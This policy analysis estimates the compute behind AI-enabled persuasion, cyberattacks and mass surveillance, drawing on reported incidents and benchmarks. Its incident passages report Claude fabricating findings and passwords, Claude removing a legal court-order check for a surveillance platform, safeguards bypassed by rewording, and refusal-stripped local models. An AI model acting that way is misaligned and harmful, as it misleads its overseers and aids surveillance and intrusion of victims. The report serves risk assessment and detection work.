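Tailoring messages more finely to each person may not make them much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models information about the people they were trying to persuade, such as their existing opinions, age and party, moved those people's opinions by only an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale.

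### Ten million conversations a day

Suppose an operation writes 1,000 tokens a day to each of ten million people. That is 10 billion tokens a day, or about 116,000 per second. If a server accelerator generates 2,000 tokens per second, 58 of them could produce that volume. They would draw about 58 kilowatts and cost about $2,800 a day to rent at $2 an hour each.

A thousand tokens is a full conversation by the standards of persuasion research. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a median of seven turns and 757 words from the chatbot, or about 1,000 tokens. One such conversation a day with each person would be an extraordinarily intense campaign, while one a month with each of the ten million would take two accelerators.

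The estimate of 58 is an average, and an operation aimed at one country would need more in the evening than at four in the morning. Several other choices could raise the number much further.

Using a larger model would require more accelerators. A B200 running Kimi K2.6 wrote about 380 tokens per second in SemiAnalysis' test, so the operation would need 305 of them. Writing several versions of each reply would also require more. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues made some models more persuasive by generating at least 12 candidates at every turn and sending the one that a second model rated highest. Generating 12 candidates would raise the number of accelerators needed from 58 to 695, plus whatever the second model needs.

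The computing power needed for rereading depends on how the operator handles old conversations. A model retains nothing between replies, so the software has to supply the history each time. This adds little within one short conversation, but over a month each person's history would grow to about 33,000 tokens. Rereading all of it before each of seven daily replies would mean processing 230,000 tokens per person per day. In SemiAnalysis' test of gpt-oss-120b, an H100 processed about 9,000 tokens per second, most of them input, so this would take roughly 3,000 H100s. A competent operator would instead have the model keep a few hundred tokens of notes on each person, which would remove nearly all of that computation.

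The computing power needed for generated video is much harder to reduce if everyone gets their own video. Video models vary so much in speed that the table assumes two speeds. An accelerator takes one second to generate each second of video at the faster speed and one minute at the slower speed.

| Change to the basic operation | Server accelerators | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| None: 1,000 tokens of text per person per day | 58 | 58 kilowatts |
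| Kimi K2.6 writes the text | 305 (B200s) | Over 300 kilowatts |
| The model writes 12 versions of each reply | 695 | 700 kilowatts |
| The model rereads a month of history before each reply | About 3,000 (H100s) | 3 megawatts |
| Each person also gets a 30-second video daily, at the faster speed | About 3,500 | 3.5 megawatts |
| The same video at the slower speed | About 208,000 | 208 megawatts |

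A cloud company would see even the smallest of these as a customer, and would probably look closely at an order for several hundred accelerators. A utility or a satellite analyst would have little reason to notice the operation until it had thousands of accelerators in one place. So a well-run operation would become hard to hide when it added personal video, though it would clearly be large enough for outsiders to find only at the slower speed. Even then, the operator could split 3,500 accelerators among 35 sites of 100.

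Noticing the computing would still not identify the operation, since a customer-service company's model also exchanges short messages with millions of people.

### Do larger models and longer conversations persuade more?

Larger models persuade more, but not by enough to make an influence operation depend on them. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about political issues. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 1.59-point gain in persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in scale.

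Choosing the best of 12 replies raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That is probably right, but they chose the replies with a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o, a closed model, trained on 56,283 conversations with people whose opinions they had measured. Someone working alone would have to train a substitute, and such conversations might be harder to get than the accelerators.

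The evidence for longer exchanges is stronger. In the same experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with elite debaters, among others. The AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters, and wrote 294 words per reply to their 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Because they applied both limits together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

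An operation would therefore need the longer replies to get the full effect. Six replies of 294 words come to about 2,350 tokens, which raises the estimate for ten million people from 58 accelerators to 136. With a small model, some of the extra length might also add nothing. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), in which another model judged the conversations, found that weaker models stopped improving earlier in a six-turn exchange and that smaller ones sometimes repeated their arguments.

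It is less clear that models persuade people by packing replies with facts. Both sets of experiments by Hackenburg's teams link persuasion to the number of checkable claims. But Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that telling models to use facts and evidence gave no overall advantage, and made GPT-5 a good deal less persuasive.

Most of the effect also fades. In the 2026 debating experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers followed up with participants five to ten months later. An operation seeking lasting changes of opinion might therefore have to keep talking to people, but one trying to influence an election a week away would not need to.

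### What documented operations have done

The operations that investigators have described look much more like broadcasting than like conversation. Anthropic rated most of its nine influence cases on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six:

| Operation | Reported activity | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
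| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Iranian exiled opposition | Cloned activist's account, profiles of people in Iran, networks of Instagram accounts | 2 |
| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts | 3 |
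| Campaign linked to UAE officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content, also spread on Telegram | 4 |

A home computer could easily generate any of the text described here. At 1,000 tokens each, the French agency's articles would take one gaming card 62 hours. Despite its volume, most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement, though in several cases the company had stopped the operation before it could build a following. State media, which already had radio frequencies and television channels, reached the largest real audiences.

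The Iranian opposition case came closest to mass conversation. People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, used Claude to read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and then chat with the activist's contacts in the same style, apparently without the contacts knowing. They also analysed 51,944 archived messages to build profiles of dozens of people in Iran. If the posts and messages averaged 100 tokens, a model on a gaming card could process them all in about an hour. The operation depended on an identity that its targets already trusted, and copying one activist gave it access to dozens of people rather than millions.

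GoLaxy may have the means to go further. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes it as a Beijing technology company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Lawfare, leaked documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates false personas. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy used DeepSeek's open reasoning model for the personas and seems to have aimed operations at Taiwan and Hong Kong. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) says GoLaxy's platform works with supercomputers from Sugon, which has also invested in GoLaxy. An operator with a partner like that doesn't need to rent accelerators from a foreign cloud company, so that company's customer checks would not find it.

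### Swarms, and the shortage of attention

Schroeder and colleagues argue that the main danger comes from many AI personas acting together. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like a majority view by having seemingly unrelated personas express it in many communities at once. Because people take cues from what others seem to believe, this could change their views without persuasive arguments.

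Schroeder and colleagues contrast this with Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which relied on human staff. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the operation's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder's team thinks AI could overcome the limits of cost and speed that held back such operations.

A swarm would need less computing power than ten million private conversations, because many people can read the same public post. Two H100s running gpt-oss-120b could support 10,000 personas that each read 100,000 tokens and write 100 posts of 100 tokens a day. So if swarms are still rare, a shortage of computing power is unlikely to be the reason. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components are emerging but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

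The main reply to the swarm argument is that text was never scarce, and that an operation also needs accounts that survive, a way to reach people, and people willing to pay attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested this by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. Even with a $1 offer for taking part, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages. At that rate, an operation would have to show the advertisement to about 1.1 billion people to get ten million conversations.

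Without the payment, each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents to run the model. Ten million conversations would therefore cost about $36 million in advertising, compared with $2,800 for the 58 rented accelerators. The study still estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, less than its $100 estimate for ordinary campaign advertising, but the obstacle was finding enough people who would talk.

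A covert operation could avoid paying for advertising by having fake people join existing groups, but it would need many accounts. If it had as many as the Malaysian platform, each account would have to keep up conversations with 10,000 people. Someone who already controlled a popular chatbot or messaging app would need neither advertising nor many fake accounts. Chen and colleagues warn about malicious actors taking over AI systems that people trust for political information.

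The reply is convincing for mass conversation but less so for other uses of a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass journalists, politicians and dissidents. Harassment doesn't need a mass audience, because only the victim has to see the messages.

### What platforms can see

Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI tipped it off about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. An operation that runs its own model avoids both companies, but it still has to publish on other people's services.

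Those services can see when accounts were created, where they log in from, whom they follow and when they post. The French agency's network left such clues. It registered its domains within ten weeks, created most of its commenting accounts in June and July 2025, and once published nearly identical articles on different sites within three minutes. A service can't read the messages in a private encrypted chat, but it can see one account writing to thousands of strangers. A compute monitor would detect none of this, even if it covered every accelerator the operation used.

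Operators are learning to hide these patterns. The Malaysian platform made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and regularly changed their cookies and internet addresses. Language models also make it easy to vary the wording, which defeats detectors that look for copied text. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan continuously for accounts whose behaviour is too coordinated to be independent, but they expect attackers to imitate real grassroots movements, which can also appear suddenly. Requiring proof that each account belongs to a person would make a swarm harder to run. It would also shut out people without identity documents and, unless verified people could post without revealing their names, endanger dissidents who need to stay anonymous.

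Platforms may not want to look very hard for fake accounts, since these inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest independent audits of bot traffic, and excluding platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores.

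## Cyberattacks, from one intrusion to long agent campaigns

Using a model to write one piece of malware, or harmful software, takes a few seconds on an accelerator. Searching thousands of programs for undiscovered flaws could occupy a data centre for a month. Breaking into one network, or many at once, requires an amount of computing power between these two.

Attackers increasingly do this work with agents, which run commands, read the results and decide what to try next. Agents read far more than they write, so the estimates below count both input and output tokens. The estimates use speeds SemiAnalysis measured, about 9,000 tokens per second for an H100 running gpt-oss-120b and 3,400 for a B200 running Kimi K2.6.

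### One piece of malware

*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026) counts the tokens that models used to write malware samples. The average was 8,100 per sample with short prompts and 40,600 with much longer ones. A busy H100 processes 40,600 tokens in under five seconds. A gaming card would take at most 17 minutes, even if it had to generate all of them.

Much of the misuse that Anthropic catches is of this kind. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. Of these, 69 per cent had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5 per cent had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. The researchers picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so the proportions may not hold for attackers in general. The share of accounts rated medium risk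 or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of the year, although better detection may explain some of that.

Ransomware locks, steals or destroys a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built an academic prototype in which a language model makes the decisions and writes both the code and the ransom note. A complete run took about 23,000 tokens.

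The prototype ran open-weight models on a machine with two Nvidia L40 accelerators. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, would fit on a gaming card at only 14 gigabytes, but it was less reliable. Its encryption code followed the intended standard in one of eight runs that otherwise worked, while the code from gpt-oss-120b always did. The minimum hardware needed may therefore matter more here than the number of tokens.

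The 23,000-token figure also leaves out most of a real attack. Raz and colleagues assumed that the attacker was already on the victim's computer, and their prototype did not spread to other machines or try to avoid security software.

### One intrusion

Breaking through a whole network takes thousands of times as many tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI normally gives a model up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

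A busy H100 could process that many tokens in about three hours, for about $6 in rent. A single attempt would take longer, because the agent must wait for the result of each step. If the agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, a gaming card would need about 27 hours for the writing and 13 for the reading, and would use 23 kilowatt-hours of electricity. So a home computer could handle even a full attempt, if a model small enough to run on it is good enough to succeed.

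Hosted models' prices are consistent with such small amounts of computing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An earlier estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was $12,500. Crosley explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this estimate priced every token as output, which is several times the price of input. Most of an agent's tokens are input because it keeps rereading its own history, and providers often charge even less for text that the model has already processed.

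### GTG-1002: thirty targets at once

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes the operation to the Chinese state. A few of the intrusions succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second.

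Suppose that "several" means five. The number of accelerators then depends on the length of each request and the size of the model:

| Tokens per request | H100s running gpt-oss-120b | B200s running Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 read, 1,000 written | about 5 | about 13 |
| 50,000 read, 1,000 written | about 28 | about 74 |

The bottom row assumes that the model processes the agent's whole history from scratch at every step. Software that keeps the processed history in memory would bring the numbers much closer to those in the top row. Either way, the best-known AI cyberattack would need fewer than 100 accelerators at its peak. A cloud company would see a customer of moderate size, and a utility would have no reason to notice.

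The group would probably have run short of people before chips. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. At that ratio, one person working without a break could supervise about 25 such jobs at once. If each job were a single agent writing 40 tokens per second, all 25 would need about three H100s. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

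The group's methods were not unusually varied either. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many. The researchers think the group stood out because its software let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. Such software needs very little computing power of its own, and attackers can now download versions of it.

### Campaigns that last for weeks or months

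By September 2026, Anthropic had found this way of working among criminals and lone activists as well as states:

| Operation | Who ran it | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Suspected Russian state espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | In one theft, login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
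| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in about four days |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 |

Some of the work in these operations continues indefinitely. GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products detected its malware and keep rebuilding it until it went undetected. GTG-10007 ran 13 agents on a schedule to collect published military and government material, and the agents kept working while their owners were away.

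A longer campaign uses more computing in total, but it doesn't need more accelerators at any one time. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the security company Acronis, describes a single operator in Taiwan who used 12 agents to attack hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, with thefts of medical and personal data. If each agent wrote 40 tokens per second without a pause and read 25 times as much, two H100s running gpt-oss-120b would be enough. Renting them for six months would cost about $17,500, so the operator would look to a cloud company like a small customer who pays every month.

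Even that much may be hard for one person to get. The operator built the system with commercial models, but these refused to do the hacking, as did Chinese open-source models offered commercially. The operator then switched to locally run models whose refusals had been removed. According to Acronis, these were less effective and short of computing resources. The agents also made mistakes, produced more data than one person could handle, and skipped a military base in Honduras because they classified it as outside their instructions. More hardware would have eased the shortage of computing resources, but it might have added to the excess data.

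### When more tokens bring more success

Computing power matters most when an attack is difficult enough that a model usually fails. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ starting rate + gain per doubling × number of doublings

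So each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points for each. To gain another 25 points at the same rate, the attacker would have to multiply the number of tokens by 25 again, to 1.25 billion.

The attacker can afford several more doublings because the starting amounts are so low, even though the rule makes further improvement look expensive. An H100 could process 1.25 billion tokens in 39 hours of full use, for less than $80. Time is the bigger problem, because one agent processing those tokens in sequence might take weeks.

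Raising the token limit helped with the hardest tasks. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of high limits than older ones did, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in later AISI tests the newest models scored higher still with more than 100 million tokens. A limit that was more than enough for last year's models may therefore be too low to show what this year's can do.

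Longer attempts eventually stop being worthwhile. Irregular, a company that ran similar tests alongside AISI, suggests measuring this with a simple ratio:

cost per success = cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

At small budgets the ratio is high because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. Beyond that point, an attacker would do better to start a new attempt than to let the agent continue.

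AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond, so a model can set off an alarm and start again without penalty. In a real attack on a company that watches its network, a failed attempt could lead the staff to close the weakness that the next attempt needs. The logarithmic rule therefore probably works best for tasks that attackers can practise on their own machines.

### Searching software for unknown flaws

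Finding flaws in software is such a task. An attacker can download a program and have agents examine it for as long as they like without its maker noticing. Flaws the maker doesn't know about, called zero-days, are valuable because no fix exists yet. One of GTG-10007's automated workflows examined the software of network equipment and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

A search also divides easily among accelerators, because agents can examine different programs or make separate attempts at the same one. This favours anyone who owns a large cluster. In the tests with the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular, which limited the number of steps instead, paid up to $20 for most hard challenges and nearly $100 for some of the hardest. At those prices, a thousand attempts would cost between $10,000 and $100,000.

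Suppose that each attempt uses 50 million tokens, and that the attacker runs gpt-oss-120b and wants to finish in 30 days:

| Search | Total tokens | H100s needed | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, 1,000 attempts | 50 billion | 3 | $3,100 |
| 10,000 programs, 10 attempts each | 5 trillion | 215 | $310,000 |
| 10,000 programs, 100 attempts each | 50 trillion | 2,150 | $3.1 million |

With Kimi K2.6, the attacker would need about 2.6 times as many accelerators, all of them B200s. The largest search would then need about 5,600, enough that a utility or a satellite analyst would have some chance of noticing the site. A single gaming card running one agent at a time would need about 20 hours per attempt, or more than two years for the attempts in the first row of the table.

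It is less clear how much more harm an attacker could do with the extra computing power. A flaw helps only if the chosen victims use the program that contains it, and someone has to confirm that the flaw is real. An attacker who already has a dozen useful flaws may gain little from another thousand. A state that wanted to attack many countries at once, or to keep replacing flaws as software makers fixed them, would have more use for a large stock.

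The same search also helps defenders, who can fix the flaws they find. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, run with the security company Trail of Bits, aims to make open-source software more secure. A cloud company that noticed a customer using thousands of accelerators to examine code could not tell from the computing whether the customer would report the flaws or exploit them.

### Does ordinary hacking still need the best models?

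Most attackers don't need zero-days, because many organisations leave known weaknesses unfixed. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Lawfare) that routine hacking no longer requires a frontier model. His main example is a man in Addis Ababa who breached at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The man had so little skill that he edited his résumé, which included his full name, on a server he was using for attacks. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own hardware.

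Measurements by AISI mostly support the general claim. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and got as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. That puts it four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also rates its cyber abilities as similar to Opus 4.6's. Opus 4.5 was one of the two models the man used, so a downloadable model with comparable skill has been available since the summer.

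The results are less helpful for judging whether a desktop computer would be enough. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as candidates for the best open-weight model, not because they were easy to run. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. A much smaller model might struggle with a long attack too. If models for gaming cards still trail the frontier by about a year, they should reach the level of Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, around the end of 2026. The Acronis operator's trouble with local models is a reason to doubt that they had already reached it.

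UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a clearer picture of where open-weight models fall short:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Full control gained through flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

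On the simulated network, an attacker could make up for a weaker model by using more computing power. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, it needs ten attempts on average for each success, which would take at most a billion tokens. The best models would need about one and a half attempts. But the estimate for Kimi K3 is based on a single success, which is very weak evidence, and the true rate could be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent.

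Retrying looks much less promising for the Chrome flaws because no attempts succeeded, although a larger budget might have produced a few successes. Uren's argument therefore holds for attacks on poorly defended organisations, which is all he claims. Attackers who want to turn difficult flaws into working attacks still have good reason to prefer the best closed models. Moonshot has since cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the newest open-weight model isn't necessarily the best for this purpose.

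Safeguards on closed models do not reliably stop attackers either. The man in Addis Ababa told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each flag by rewording the request. The Acronis operator, by contrast, was repeatedly asked for proof of permission. Uren points out that legitimate security testers make the same requests as criminals, so even a provider that reads every prompt may misjudge the customer.

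### Attacks at someone else's expense

Some attackers use other people's accelerators instead of buying or renting their own. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server. Someone sent it the full instructions for an attack agent, apparently expecting a real model to carry them out. The agent was supposed to find new targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone for approval.

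If each step involved reading 8,000 tokens and writing 1,000, the run would total 900 million tokens. A busy H100 could process them in 28 hours. A single agent writing 50 tokens per second would take about 23 days and use only a small part of a server's capacity. If the run used a paid account, the owner would be billed about $765, at the 85 cents per million tokens that AISI's attempts with Opus cost. A small company might notice the charge, but a large one could easily miss it.

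When attackers run a model on a hijacked server, the computing shows up in the victim's electricity use or on the victim's invoice. A cloud company that checked its customer's identity would find a real business with a good reason to run a model. If the attackers also installed cryptocurrency-mining software, the server's owner would probably notice the mining first, since it uses as much processing power as it can get.

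Anthropic's September report contains similar cases involving stolen keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a hosted model. GTG-50029 ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and GTG-50020 switched to its victims' keys as soon as it had them. Anthropic notes that a stolen key is worth money, gives attackers free computing and makes their activity look like the key owner's.

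Attackers who hijack a self-hosted server also avoid having a model provider read their prompts. But the server's owner can read them, as Symantec did, so these attackers give up the main benefit of self-hosting. Many seem willing to take that risk. Symantec's decoy server received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, most of them looking for AI services or trying stolen keys.

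### What the victim's network shows

A cyberattack has to reach the victim's computers, so defenders may notice it there even if nobody can see the attacker's accelerators. But the attack may involve very little data. When the ransomware prototype ran on a simulated company server, its traffic to and from the model stayed below 30 kilobytes per second. It also encrypted only the files that the model classified as valuable, which avoided the burst of disk activity that often reveals ransomware.

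In that prototype, the infected computer had to contact the model, so a company could in principle block or inspect connections to AI services it doesn't use. Raz and colleagues recommend this, along with decoy files that no legitimate user would open. Blocking connections works less well against an agent that runs on the attacker's side, because the victim's network then carries only the agent's commands and the replies, much as it would if a person were typing.

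Speed may help tell the two apart. GTG-1002 worked faster than people could, and an agent that tries hundreds of services in a few minutes will leave an unusual pattern in the victim's logs. But the attacker can slow the agent down, which also reduces the number of accelerators it needs. Ordinary security software may miss even an agent that makes no effort to hide. When AISI let agents attack a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity.

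## Mass surveillance and large populations of agents

If any misuse of a self-hosted model needs a data centre, it should be mass surveillance or a large population of agents, because the harm in both comes from running a model on a huge amount of material, or for a huge number of hours, without pause. A government that reads everyone's messages wrongs each person, and it can also make the whole country careful about what it writes. Ten AI agents might do the work of a small office, while 100,000 could do the work of a ministry.

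### Reading about 100 million people

Suppose a government wants a model to read 10,000 tokens a day about each of 100 million people. That is about 7,500 words per person, enough for most people's messages and posts. The total is a trillion tokens a day, or 11.6 million per second.

Nearly all of this is reading, which is cheaper than writing. In Epoch AI's model of a 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6, an 8,000-token prompt takes about a millisecond of arithmetic, so the rack could read 8 million tokens per second. Real chips reached only about 65 per cent of their advertised speed, which lowers the figure to 5.2 million. Three racks would be enough. The speeds that SemiAnalysis measured give much larger numbers:

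| Model and hardware | Tokens per second per accelerator | Accelerators | Power at 1 kilowatt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 in 72-chip racks, modelled, reading only | about 72,000 | 216 (three racks) | 0.2 megawatts |
| gpt-oss-120b on H100s, measured | about 9,000 | about 1,290 | 1.3 megawatts |
| Kimi K2.6 on B200s, measured | about 3,450 | about 3,360 | 3.4 megawatts |

The measured servers were also writing one token for every eight they read, and they had to answer each user promptly. A surveillance system could collect messages and process them in large batches, so it should achieve higher throughput. But the top row is a calculation, and Epoch AI's model gives much higher speeds than tests on real servers, so roughly 1,000 to 3,000 accelerators seems a safer guess than 216.

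This is surprisingly little computing power. Renting 1,290 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $62,000 a day, or 23 cents a year for each person watched. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the world's AI providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second, more than 400 times as many as this system would. A site of one to three megawatts is also too small for satellite analysts to reliably identify as a data centre.

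Surveillance would be easier to detect if it used a larger model or richer data. Kimi K3 has about three times as many active parameters as K2.6, so by the same scaling it would need nearly 11,000 B200s. Video would add to that. If a million cameras each sent one picture a second and the model needed 250 tokens per picture, it would have to process 250 million tokens per second, which would take about 28,000 H100s running at the speed in the table. But a sensible operator would use specialised software to recognise faces and number plates, and keep the language model for the few pictures that needed interpretation.

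At the other extreme, an RTX 5090 gaming card that reads 2,077 tokens per second could process 10,000 tokens a day about each of nearly 18,000 people. Many opposition movements have fewer active members than that. A government therefore needs a data centre only if it tries to watch everyone, rather than people it has already identified.

### Filtering with a small model first

Even watching everyone takes less computing if a small model reads all the text and passes only the suspicious part to a large one. The saving depends mainly on how many active parameters each model has:

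share of computing left = small model's active parameters ÷ large model's active parameters + share of text passed on

Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters. A filter with 3 billion that passed on 1 per cent of the text would leave 3 ÷ 32 + 0.01, or about 10 per cent of the original computing. Applied to the largest estimate in the table above, the formula gives:

| Filter | Text passed on | Computing left | B200s needed |
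|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 100% | about 3,360 |
| 3 billion active parameters | 10% | 19% | about 650 |
| 3 billion active parameters | 1% | 10% | about 350 |
| 1 billion active parameters | 1% | 4% | about 140 |

In the last two rows, the filter uses most of the computing power, so passing on even less text would barely reduce the total. A filter that needs less computation would reduce it more, and a keyword search needs no accelerator.

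A small model will miss some coded language and jokes, and it will also flag innocent people. One per cent of a trillion tokens a day is 10 billion tokens, far more than any staff could check. A court would object to evidence this unreliable, but a security service that detains people on suspicion might accept it. With filtering, a few hundred accelerators could therefore monitor a nation, though poorly. They could fit in a ministry's basement, and their power draw would be similar to that of many other large buildings.

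### What security services have done with models

The clearest case of mass surveillance with self-hosted models comes from Mali. According to Anthropic, a single user, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings. A language model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the user had Claude remove that check from the component that writes the dossiers.

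The finished platform runs entirely on local machines with local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the design work but did not affect the platform.

Reading 10,000 tokens a day about each of the 25 million SIM cards would take about 320 H100s running gpt-oss-120b. Lakana 360 may need far fewer, because ordinary database software can collect and sort the whole population's call records, and the model would need to run only when an officer asks for a dossier. If officers asked for 1,000 dossiers a day and the model read 100,000 tokens for each, one H100 could do the day's reading in about three hours.

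The other operations that Anthropic describes also look small. A unit linked to Iran's security agencies analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. At 100 tokens per tweet, a gaming card could process them all in about two hours. A Chinese office that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts, and now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. If it produced 5,000 a month and each required processing 100,000 tokens, the same card could process a month's worth in less than three days.

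These cases aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that a security service gains a good deal from a model long before it can read everything. The Chinese office also needs fewer staff, so fewer people might refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

Claude's refusals were easy to get around. It declined to write one weekly report for a Chinese police academy student, but the student reworded the request and got advice that named ten private citizens to bring under "control". The student would not have had to reword the request for a self-hosted model with its refusals removed.

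### How well open-weight models do an analyst's work

The cost of an analyst's time has been most people's main protection against this kind of attention. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) makes this argument and tests how much of an analyst's work AI models, including open-weight ones, can do.

In one test, models had to match accounts on different social networks that belonged to the same person, using invented posts about two fictional protest movements. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did about as well as the best closed models on the easy and medium cases, but fell behind when the evidence was sparse and people were careful. It did about as well as Claude Opus 5 at sorting people into targets, associates and bystanders. A person would need about two and a half hours just to read a typical case of 37,000 words, while Claude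 Mythos Preview read and assessed one in about 11 minutes.

Another test used real tweets from 2010. From a week of someone's posts, the models had to estimate where that person lived:

| Model | Weights | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 20.1 km |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 26.4 km |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 31.0 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 31.3 km |
| Always guessing New York City | | 727 km |

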